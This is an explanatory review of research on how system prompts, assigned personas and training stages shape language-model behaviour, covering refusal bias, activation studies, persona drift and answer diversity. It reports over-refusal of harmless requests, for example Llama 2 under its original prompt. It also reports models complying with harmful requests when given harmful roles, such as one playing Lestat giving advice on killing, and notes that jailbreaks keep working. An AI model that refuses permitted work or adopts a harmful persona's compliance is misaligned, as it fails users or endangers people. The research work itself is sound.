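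People's questionnaire results helped to predict which replies they would identify with, so the two measures are related and some agreement should have appeared in the models too. Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing and answer in a consistent and socially desirable way. When the team rewrote the statements to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers to statements about the same trait became less consistent.

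Song and colleagues also assigned the models demographic roles. These roles shifted questionnaire answers in the same directions as in real people, but did not shift the probabilities of ready-made replies in this way. This is a good reason to doubt that Grok, told to be a CFO, would also give a CFO's advice on heating a house. It is not proof, because the study did not test professional roles or let the models write their own replies. The same doubt applies to the New York Times's test of Grok's politics, which relied on survey questions.

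### The "helpful assistant" line itself

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested the line "You are a helpful assistant" most directly. They had GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", such as the "fruitful facilitator" in their paper's title. All 30 phrases mean roughly the same thing, so differences between their results show how sensitive a model is to wording alone. Other personas have an effect of their own only if their results differ by more than that.

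On factual questions and on a test of social bias, which measures how often a model falls back on stereotypes, the 30 versions mostly scored close to the result with no persona. The other personas varied more in every model and on every dataset. The largest gap was for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the best persona ("asexual person") beat the worst ("person with fascism ideology") by 38.56 percentage points. GPT-4 was much steadier, with an average gap of 4.58 points across three tests. All these models date from 2024 or before, and current ones may well be steadier still.

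The line "You are a helpful assistant" probably changes so little because the helpful assistant is already the model's default role. On factual questions, adding or omitting it has little effect on accuracy, as long as the prompt still explains the task and the form of the answer. For following instructions, the safest choice is the system prompt the model's maker recommends, which may be empty.

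There is less evidence about opinions. On attitude questionnaires, the 30 versions again gave less varied results than other personas did, but they could agree with one another and still differ from the answers a model gives without any role. None of these experiments measured how the line affects the tone or variety of a model's open-ended writing.

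## Safety instructions and the willingness to refuse

Companies put safety instructions in system prompts so that models refuse dangerous requests. When such an instruction raises the refusal rate, the model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may be refusing more of everything, including harmless questions that contain an alarming word. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tried to separate these explanations in 13 models. They found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses.

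A model's refusal rate is, on its own, a poor measure of its safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03). In one test, a small Indian model called Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

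### Discriminability and criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The method needs requests already sorted into safe and unsafe. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

The theory treats each request as providing some amount of evidence that it is unsafe. The amounts for safe requests form one bell curve, and those for unsafe requests form another, further to the right. The model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

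d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If a model refuses safe and unsafe requests at the same rate, its d′ is 0. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. The z scores are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Under a stricter system prompt, it refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones. The z scores become 1.28 and −0.84, which leaves d′ at 2.12 and lowers c to −0.22. The stricter prompt has made the model more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. If the model had refused 90% of unsafe requests and still only 10% of safe ones, d′ would have risen to 2.56.

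### The experiment

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family gives priority to one behaviour:

- **Answer:** answering directly
- **Refuse:** refusing harmful requests
- **Clarify:** asking what the user means
- **Evidence:** avoiding unsupported answers
- **Hierarchy:** obeying higher-ranking instructions over lower ones
- **Source Isolation:** ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
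- **Safe Help:** giving whatever help is safe
- **Transform:** translating or classifying a text without obeying it

Each family of prompts has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only names the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt explains when to apply it, and an explicit prompt with a fallback adds instructions for doubtful cases. The researchers also ran every model without a system prompt.

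The analysis of refusals used 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 from XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones in similar words. For example, one question is about killing a Python process and another is about killing a person. The researchers gave all 850 requests to ten open models. To save money, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests.

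Every prompt was tested on the same requests, so the choice of requests cannot explain differences between prompts, but it does affect each model's absolute d′. All the safe requests came from XSTest and two thirds of the unsafe ones from HarmBench, so differences in style between the two collections may have made safe and unsafe requests easier to tell apart.

### What the prompts changed

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity level. They then measured the influence of each factor with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1.

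The choice of model mattered most, at 0.914 for discriminability (d′) and 0.942 for the criterion. Among the open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. The DeepSeek model is a fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.29, so the further training may have greatly reduced its discriminability. Some of the difference between these two models may come from the 512-token reply limit, because the DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers.

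Prompt family affected the criterion (partial eta squared 0.286) more than discriminability (0.080). The average criterion was 0.553 under Answer prompts and 0.302 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

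Discriminability was highest under Answer prompts, at 2.46, compared with 2.28 under Clarify and 2.25 under Evidence. Most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied by model. The average effect can therefore be small even when the effects on individual models are larger, so a developer would still need to test a prompt on the model they plan to use.

Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with a fallback, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The models may have been responding to the option to refuse as much as to the greater precision, since 15 of the 24 fallback prompts mention refusing or declining, including some in the Answer family, and none of the 24 vague prompts do.

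These results agree with an earlier paper, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety prompts did not noticeably increase the separation between harmful and harmless requests in models' internal activity.

### A safety prompt compared with none

Gupta and Tanwisuth left the condition without a system prompt out of their main analysis, because it has no clarity level. Their main results therefore compare system prompts with one another. Two other studies published refusal rates on XSTest with and without a safety prompt, from which d′ and c can be calculated:

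| Model | Safety prompt | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 36.0% | 1.6% | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 96.5% | 18.8% | 2.70 | −0.46 |

The Qwen figures, from *PsychoSafe* (2026), fit Gupta and Tanwisuth's conclusion. The criterion fell by about half a standard deviation, while d′ rose by 0.15, which could be chance with 450 requests.

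The Mistral figures, from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), are an exception. The safety prompt greatly lowered the criterion, but it also raised d′ by 0.91, about three times the standard error. Mistral had released this model without moderation, so it answered most unsafe requests unless prompted not to. A safety prompt may improve discriminability in a model with little training in when to refuse.

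Röttger and colleagues also tested Llama 2, which had extensive safety training. Without a system prompt, it refused every unsafe request at least partly. Adding its original system prompt therefore could not increase the number of unsafe requests it refused, but did raise refusals of safe requests from 29.6% to 59.6%. Meta later removed that prompt.

### Six kinds of response

A model can do more than refuse or comply. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds: compliance, refusal, a clarifying question, safe help, following the higher-ranking instruction, and treating outside text as material rather than instructions. Some of the requests came from IHEval, a test of how models handle conflicting instructions.

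Six of the eight prompt families each call for one of these kinds of response, and each of the six made that kind more common. Clarifying questions rose from 32.3% of responses under the other families to 47.4% under Clarify prompts. Refusals rose from 15.5% to 20.8% under Refuse prompts, and safe help rose from 2.8% to 6.8% under Safe Help prompts. Most responses under Refuse prompts were still not refusals, partly because many of the requests were harmless.

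This variety complicates the calculation of d′. The researchers count any response to an unsafe request other than a refusal as a miss, even if the model withholds the dangerous details and offers a safe alternative. A prompt that encourages such responses can therefore lower d′ without making the model any worse at recognising danger.

### Weak points in the measurements

The three frontier models' scores are imprecise. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated their analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered, 8 of them unsafe. With three wordings of each request, each combination of family and clarity level has 24 responses to unsafe requests. After the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%, a model that makes no mistakes has a d′ of 4.45, and one missed refusal would lower it to 3.95. The researchers also left out empty responses that a provider had blocked, although for the user a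 block is much like a refusal. Gemini's top score of 4.08 is therefore weak evidence that it beats GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3.14.

The comparison between prompts is on firmer ground, because it came out the same way with and without the frontier models. These are the values of partial eta squared:

| Factor | Models and requests | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | All 13, available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 |
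| Prompt family | Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| Prompt family | All 13, same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| Clarity | All 13, available requests | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Clarity | Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| Clarity | All 13, same 28 requests | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The labels are another weakness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and one of the 13 tested, labelled every response three times without seeing the request. Its three labels agreed for 75.1% of responses, and further automated judging settled nearly all the rest. When one person labelled 105 responses from the frontier models, 68.6% of the labels matched the automated ones. They matched for 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help. The analysis of refusals is therefore more reliable than the results for some of the six kinds, though nobody checked the open models' responses in this way.

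The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If unsafe requests vary more than safe ones, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even when the model remains equally good at telling them apart. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give an example in which the true sensitivity is 1.18, but the usual formula returns 1.33 when the observer is reluctant to report a signal and 0.67 when the observer reports one readily.

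This error could hide a real benefit of safety prompts, because a prompt that made a model refuse more readily would seem to lower its d′, which might cancel out the improvement. It could also explain why d′ was highest under Answer prompts, when models were least ready to refuse. Curves of unequal width are plausible here because the unsafe requests came from two collections and the safe ones from only one. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all three models he tested, although he studied correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. To check for unequal widths in refusals, researchers would need several pairs of hit and false alarm rates for each prompt, which they could get by measuring the probability of a refusal instead of using a yes-or-no label.

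### Uses beyond safety

The same calculation works whenever a model has to choose between two responses and the right choice is known. It could test whether a system prompt reduces sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update. A hit would be disagreeing with a user who is wrong, and a false alarm would be disagreeing with one who is right. A prompt that raised both rates would have made the model disagree more often without making it better at telling when the user is wrong. The method does not suit questions about attitudes, which have no correct answer.

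Researchers have already applied it to AI agents, which must decide whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models with nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, at deciding when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have, so the two models needed opposite corrections.

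Dong and colleagues also found that a model can appear reluctant to act because it tends to answer "No". They asked models whether using a tool was wise, then whether it was a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance came mostly from a tendency to answer "No" to either question. A test of any yes-or-no judgement should therefore ask the question both ways.

New versions of a model can differ in either measure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents held back from tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, but the newer model was more ready to act. GPT-5.5 was also more ready to act than GPT-5.4, but its d′ also rose, from 1.37 to 1.78.

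Research on people shows how easily an average can mislead. *Bad News* is an online game meant to help players recognise misinformation, and early studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later reanalysis, which found that in all but two studies the game had made players more sceptical of all news without improving their ability to tell true from false. One exception, a study in India, had used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets of headlines for half of them, and found no improvement.

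## What a system prompt changes inside the model, and how long an assigned role lasts

A system prompt affects an answer by changing the calculations that produce it. In open models, researchers can record those calculations and see how much of the model a prompt affects. Usama and Chang (2026) did this for 20 system prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They concluded that a role changes much of a model's internal activity and a safety instruction changes very little. The claim about roles is better supported than the claim about safety instructions.

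### Comparing a layer's activity with and without a prompt

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (18 to 80 in the models Usama and Chang tested). Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score for two sets of activations from the same layer. Let X be the table of activations without a system prompt, with one row for each token, and let Y be the table with the prompt. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the score is

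CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both tables, and 0 when the two patterns are unrelated.

Suppose a layer had only one number per token, and three tokens had the values −1, 0 and 1 without the prompt. If the prompt changed them to 0, 0 and 3, CKA would be 0.75. If it changed them to 4, 5 and 6, CKA would still be 1, because CKA subtracts the average across tokens, which removes any shift they all share.

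Usama and Chang gave 100 questions to 17 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, under each system prompt and under none. They counted a layer as altered if its average CKA fell below 0.95. These are the average shares of altered layers in the 14 smaller models:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
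| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or illegal activities." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Personas also altered more layers than safety prompts did in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts altered 9.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

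The domain prompts also assign roles, similar to the expert roles that failed to improve accuracy on factual questions. They altered about half as many layers as the persona prompts, some of which also required a particular style. The Shakespearean actor prompt, which required answers in iambic pentameter, altered 61.2% of layers, the most of any persona prompt. Style instructions seem to change more layers than an assigned role does.

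Usama and Chang justified the threshold of 0.95 by measuring CKA under identical prompts, where it averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their own figures give (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, or about 16. That is still far outside the noise, so the mistake doesn't undermine the results. The percentage of layers counted as altered does depend on the threshold. Among the smaller models, the highest overall share was 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99, though the models' ranking hardly changed.

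The baseline may also differ between models. The six Qwen 2.5 models had low overall shares of altered layers, from 3.6% to 20.1%, but their "no prompt" condition may have contained a "helpful assistant" line that their chat template adds by default. A related problem is that one of the four prompts in the minimal group is empty. If the empty prompt altered nothing, the other three altered about 6.5% of layers on average, which is close to the figure for safety prompts.

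### Why safety prompts seem to change so little

Usama and Chang infer that a model encodes a safety instruction without deeply acting on it. They think this is why jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, keep working.

But their 100 questions were general ones, covering facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. Telling a model to refuse requests about hacking shouldn't change how it explains photosynthesis, whereas giving it the role of a grumpy old man would affect every answer. A fairer test would use requests that the safety instruction covers. Safety prompts can have large effects on those, as Röttger and colleagues found with Mistral 7B.

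CKA may also miss the relevant change. Usama and Chang cite earlier research that found refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. If a safety prompt moved every token equally far in that direction, the model would refuse more readily but CKA would remain at 1. Another of their tests suggests something like this could be happening. They trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of system prompt from the change in a layer's activations. It was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% by chance, and at least 85% of the time at every layer. Safety prompts therefore change the activations detectably at every layer, even where CKA barely changes.

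The same problem affects Usama and Chang's comparison of the safety prompts with the instruction "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." That instruction changed the layers in almost the same pattern as the safety prompts did, with an average correlation of 0.997, and they call the two kinds of instruction "computationally indistinguishable". But the correlation only compares how much each layer changed, so two prompts that changed the layers by the same amounts in opposite directions would also have a correlation near 1.

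Usama and Chang offer two kinds of evidence that altered layers affect answers. One is a comparison of 17 models, in which models with more altered layers tended to vary the wording of their answers more from one system prompt to another (a rank correlation of 0.761). Because this compares models, not types of prompt, it doesn't show that personas change answers more than safety prompts do.

The other evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations during a run and see how the output changes. Usama and Chang took activations from a run without a system prompt and put them into the five layers that the system prompt had altered most, then into the five it had altered least. They used ten coding requests and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most altered layers had the larger effect.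 The test was easy to pass, because the least altered layers received activations almost identical to those they already had. It also included no safety requests.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a way to tell which character a model is playing, which the share of altered layers doesn't show. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, and another model checked whether each answer took on the role. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the answers that did, which gave one vector, or list of numbers, for the role. They made a vector for the default assistant from the same questions, with neutral system prompts or none.

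The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's vector minus the average of the role vectors, so it points from the typical role towards the assistant. Lu and colleagues also calculated the main direction in which the roles differ from one another, without using the assistant. The two directions were similar in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical. They also steered two base models, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model writes. When steered towards the assistant end, the models continued the phrase "My job is to" by describing supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious purposes less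 often. Post-training apparently builds the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the base model can already write.

Steering also changed how fully post-trained models took on roles. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

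Steering towards the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role. Such prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering. Lu and colleagues also tried a milder method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis, τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama this way cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that moving a model along the axis changes its behaviour.

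### Drift away from the default assistant

Persona drift is a change in a model's character over the course of a conversation. To study it, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models tested had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

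The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, and only a little on how far the model had already drifted. If the user returned to debugging, the model would probably return to its assistant role.

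Lu and colleagues assigned a role, asked a harmless question and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

A model's role may be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, some lasting thousands of steps. They copied the conversation at various points and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of similar length. In one example, a model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after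 the coding session.

A judging model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. The session was originally a conversation with Claude, so most of the models were continuing another model's conversation. In a larger analysis of all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and did not grow. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects.

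The size of this drift is uncertain, because scores from five judging models conflicted even on whether the average had gone up or down. The models still identified themselves as AI assistants, so the change was mostly in tone and in how readily they stated preferences. These findings are compatible with the results on the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues measured models while they were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question.

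### How assigned roles fade

A model told to play someone else can drift back to the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The conversations lasted more than 100 rounds, and the role stayed in the system prompt throughout. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, while others were made up of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

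The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions there. They did the same with models that had no role, to check whether a fading role was turning into the default one. It was, since the models' personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same models without a role. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished answers in a role from answers without one had fallen by 41%.

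Roles faded in both kinds of conversation, but their style and consistency declined faster when users made ordinary requests. Larger models lost less of the role, though even the largest lost some. All the conversations were well within the length the models could process, so the system prompt had not been cut off.

As the roles faded, the models' safety behaviour also returned towards the default. At the start, models playing a role complied with more unsafe requests than models without one. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave advice on how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds.

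Current models also lose assigned roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judging models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 after the fourth message to 7.6 after the 28th.

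Reminders slowed the decline but did not stop it. The final score was 13.2 after repeating the full description of the role three times during the conversation, and 10.9 with a two-sentence reminder. The best method used another model to write instructions about the symptoms that had faded, and the final score was 18.9. That model used the same list of symptoms as the judges, so its instructions were well suited to raising this score and might help less with other parts of the role.

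Some of the decline may come from the conversation itself. *Stable Personas* (2026), which found a similar decline within 18 turns, notes that changes of topic may have left fewer chances to show the persona. A real student's symptoms might also become less visible as a conversation went on, and neither experiment included real students for comparison. Asking the model about its character would not show whether the conversation is the cause because, according to Leins and colleagues, models can still give answers that fit the persona when asked directly, even after their ordinary conversation has stopped showing it.

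A common explanation for fading is that the system prompt makes up less and less of the text the model is processing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) traces this explanation to a 2024 study of Llama 2 70B, which found significant drift within eight rounds when the model talked to itself. The partial success of reminders fits this explanation, but Leins and colleagues did not measure how much the models attended to the prompt.

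### When the role drops out of the prompt

A role can also disappear abruptly because of a software fault. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. One day the agent began referring to Paul as someone else. The software had included Paul's description in the system prompt only when a session began, so on later turns the model received the earlier conversation but not the description.

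Fraile Navarro recreated the fault using the automated messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. When the software sent the description every time, the model stayed in Paul's role in all 20 sessions. When it sent the description only once, the fault occurred in 37 of 40 sessions. One automated message was enough to cause it, and 15 had no greater effect. But if the model had instead just talked with a person, in a conversation that strongly showed Paul's character, it stayed in the role in all 20 sessions, even without the description. Restoring the description returned the model to the role every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five conversations where the model had already begun to treat Paul as someone else.

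The change was sometimes hard to notice. In ten sessions where the user's message did not mention Paul by name, the agent's replies seemed normal. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", it identified itself as Claude every time. The character learned in training may not fully explain this answer, because the software's own long system prompt was still in place and could have supplied the name. The experiments also covered only one model.

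### When a model returns to the default and when it leaves

In these experiments, models lost their assigned roles over tens of turns, faster when users gave them ordinary tasks, and sometimes at once when the prompt no longer included the role. Models without an assigned role became less like the assistant when users disclosed painful feelings or pressed them about their own nature. Both patterns fit the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends largely on the latest message. A confession, for example, calls for a reply more like a friend's than an assistant's, unlike a request for a recipe.

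The latest message can't fully explain why a role fades, though, because the role also faded in conversations that stayed on the student's school day, a subject that suited it. It is also unclear whether the model's activations move back along the Assistant Axis as a role fades, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues and Leins and colleagues judged the text of the replies and did not track activations. Judging the replies and tracking activations in the same conversations would show whether the return to the default and the drift away from it are opposite movements along one line.

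## Where answer variety is lost in the training of Olmo 3

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models when asked the same question repeatedly. Karouzos and colleagues tried to find out which stage of training is responsible, using Olmo 3 because Ai2 has released a checkpoint from every stage. In one version of the model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the loss. In another, preference training also accounted for a large share. They attribute this difference to the training data, which is plausible, but their comparison can't prove it.

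### Three routes from one base model

Ai2 trained one base model with 7 billion weights in three ways. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Ai2 trained the RL-Zero version with reinforcement learning but without supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
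|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million examples with reasoning, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards |
| Instruct | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Separate versions for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix |

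Ai2 made Instruct by training the Think fine-tune further on the Instruct examples, instead of starting from the base model. RL-Zero has six versions, two of which were trained for longer. With the base model and three checkpoints each for Think and Instruct, that makes 13 models.

The 15 tasks range from sums with one right answer to requests with many good ones. They include summarizing news articles, writing short programs, solving maths problems, following instructions, discussing contested values and writing stories. For most tasks, the researchers used 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each prompt from every model. They deleted Think's written reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only its final answers.

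Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in four ways. Two of these, mean embedding distance and the Vendi Score, measure differences in meaning. They use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The measure of wording is called EAD, for expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. It counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the 16 answers. For each length, the score is

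EAD = U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

where T is the total number of sequences, U is the number of different ones and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different sequences one would expect from T random picks among V possibilities. When T is small compared with V, EAD is close to U/T, so a text that seldom repeats itself scores near 1.

The remaining measure scores disagreement, using a classifier that estimates how likely the sentences in one answer are to imply or contradict those in another. The score is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are neutral on average, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement.

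### The loss at each stage

These are the changes in mean embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's figure, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between two answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 distinct answers out of 16.

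Results for single tasks differ widely from these averages. In Instruct, preference training removed 53% of the base model's variety on one set of news summaries but only 2% on WildBench, a collection of real users' requests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, preference training raised variety by 21%, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but it also improved little on many tasks. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A model that has hardly changed should keep its variety, so RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can turn a base model into a good assistant without narrowing its answers.

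### More varied wording, narrower meaning

The wording of answers often became more varied as their meaning narrowed. For stories, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Both changes can happen at once because EAD counts repeated phrases and embeddings reflect content. If a model writes 16 stories in which a lighthouse keeper finds a letter from his dead wife, but words each one differently, EAD will be high even though the plot is the same. A base model might instead write 16 unrelated stories but repeat phrases within each one, which would lower EAD.

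EAD rose partly because the base model started low. Even at its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36 for stories, far below Think. Wording became less varied on some tasks. For one set of news summaries, EAD fell from 0.67 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.48 in Instruct, and it also fell for GSM8K.

On PRISM, which has questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic variety, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, with a disagreement score of 1.04. Instruct's score was 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was presenting different viewpoints or being inconsistent.

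### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some loss of variety is useful. Wrong answers differ from correct ones and from each other, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give more uniform answers. To separate this effect from a narrowing among correct answers, the researchers calculated the embedding distance twice on six tasks with automatic checks, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones alone. If the distance among correct answers falls as much as the distance among all answers, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers, but if it stays the same, the model has only stopped giving wrong ones.

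IFEval asks for answers that meet a checkable condition, such as a word limit, and MBPP asks for short Python programs. Karouzos and colleagues put the share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers at 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. Their averages for the base model and Think are:

| Task | Model | Correct | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Base | 45% | 0.349 | 0.333 |
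| IFEval | Think | 79% | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| MBPP | Base | 19% | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| MBPP | Think | 44% | 0.089 | 0.064 |

Subtracting these averages gives higher shares. On IFEval, the distance fell by 0.153 among all answers and by 0.146 among correct ones, which is 95% as much. On MBPP, it fell by 0.202 and 0.132, or 65%. The researchers may have averaged over prompts or models differently. IFEval has the larger share by either calculation, but by subtraction, narrowing also accounts for most of the loss on MBPP.

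Even 65% could be too low. Distance among correct answers can be measured only on prompts with at least two correct answers, and a base model that succeeds 19% of the time will mostly produce two on easier problems. If easier problems have fewer different solutions, the base model's figure understates the variety it would show on the full set.

After longer training on code, one RL-Zero version solved about 66% of the problems in HumanEval, another programming test, while the base model solved fewer than 20%. Its overall variety rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the distance among correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

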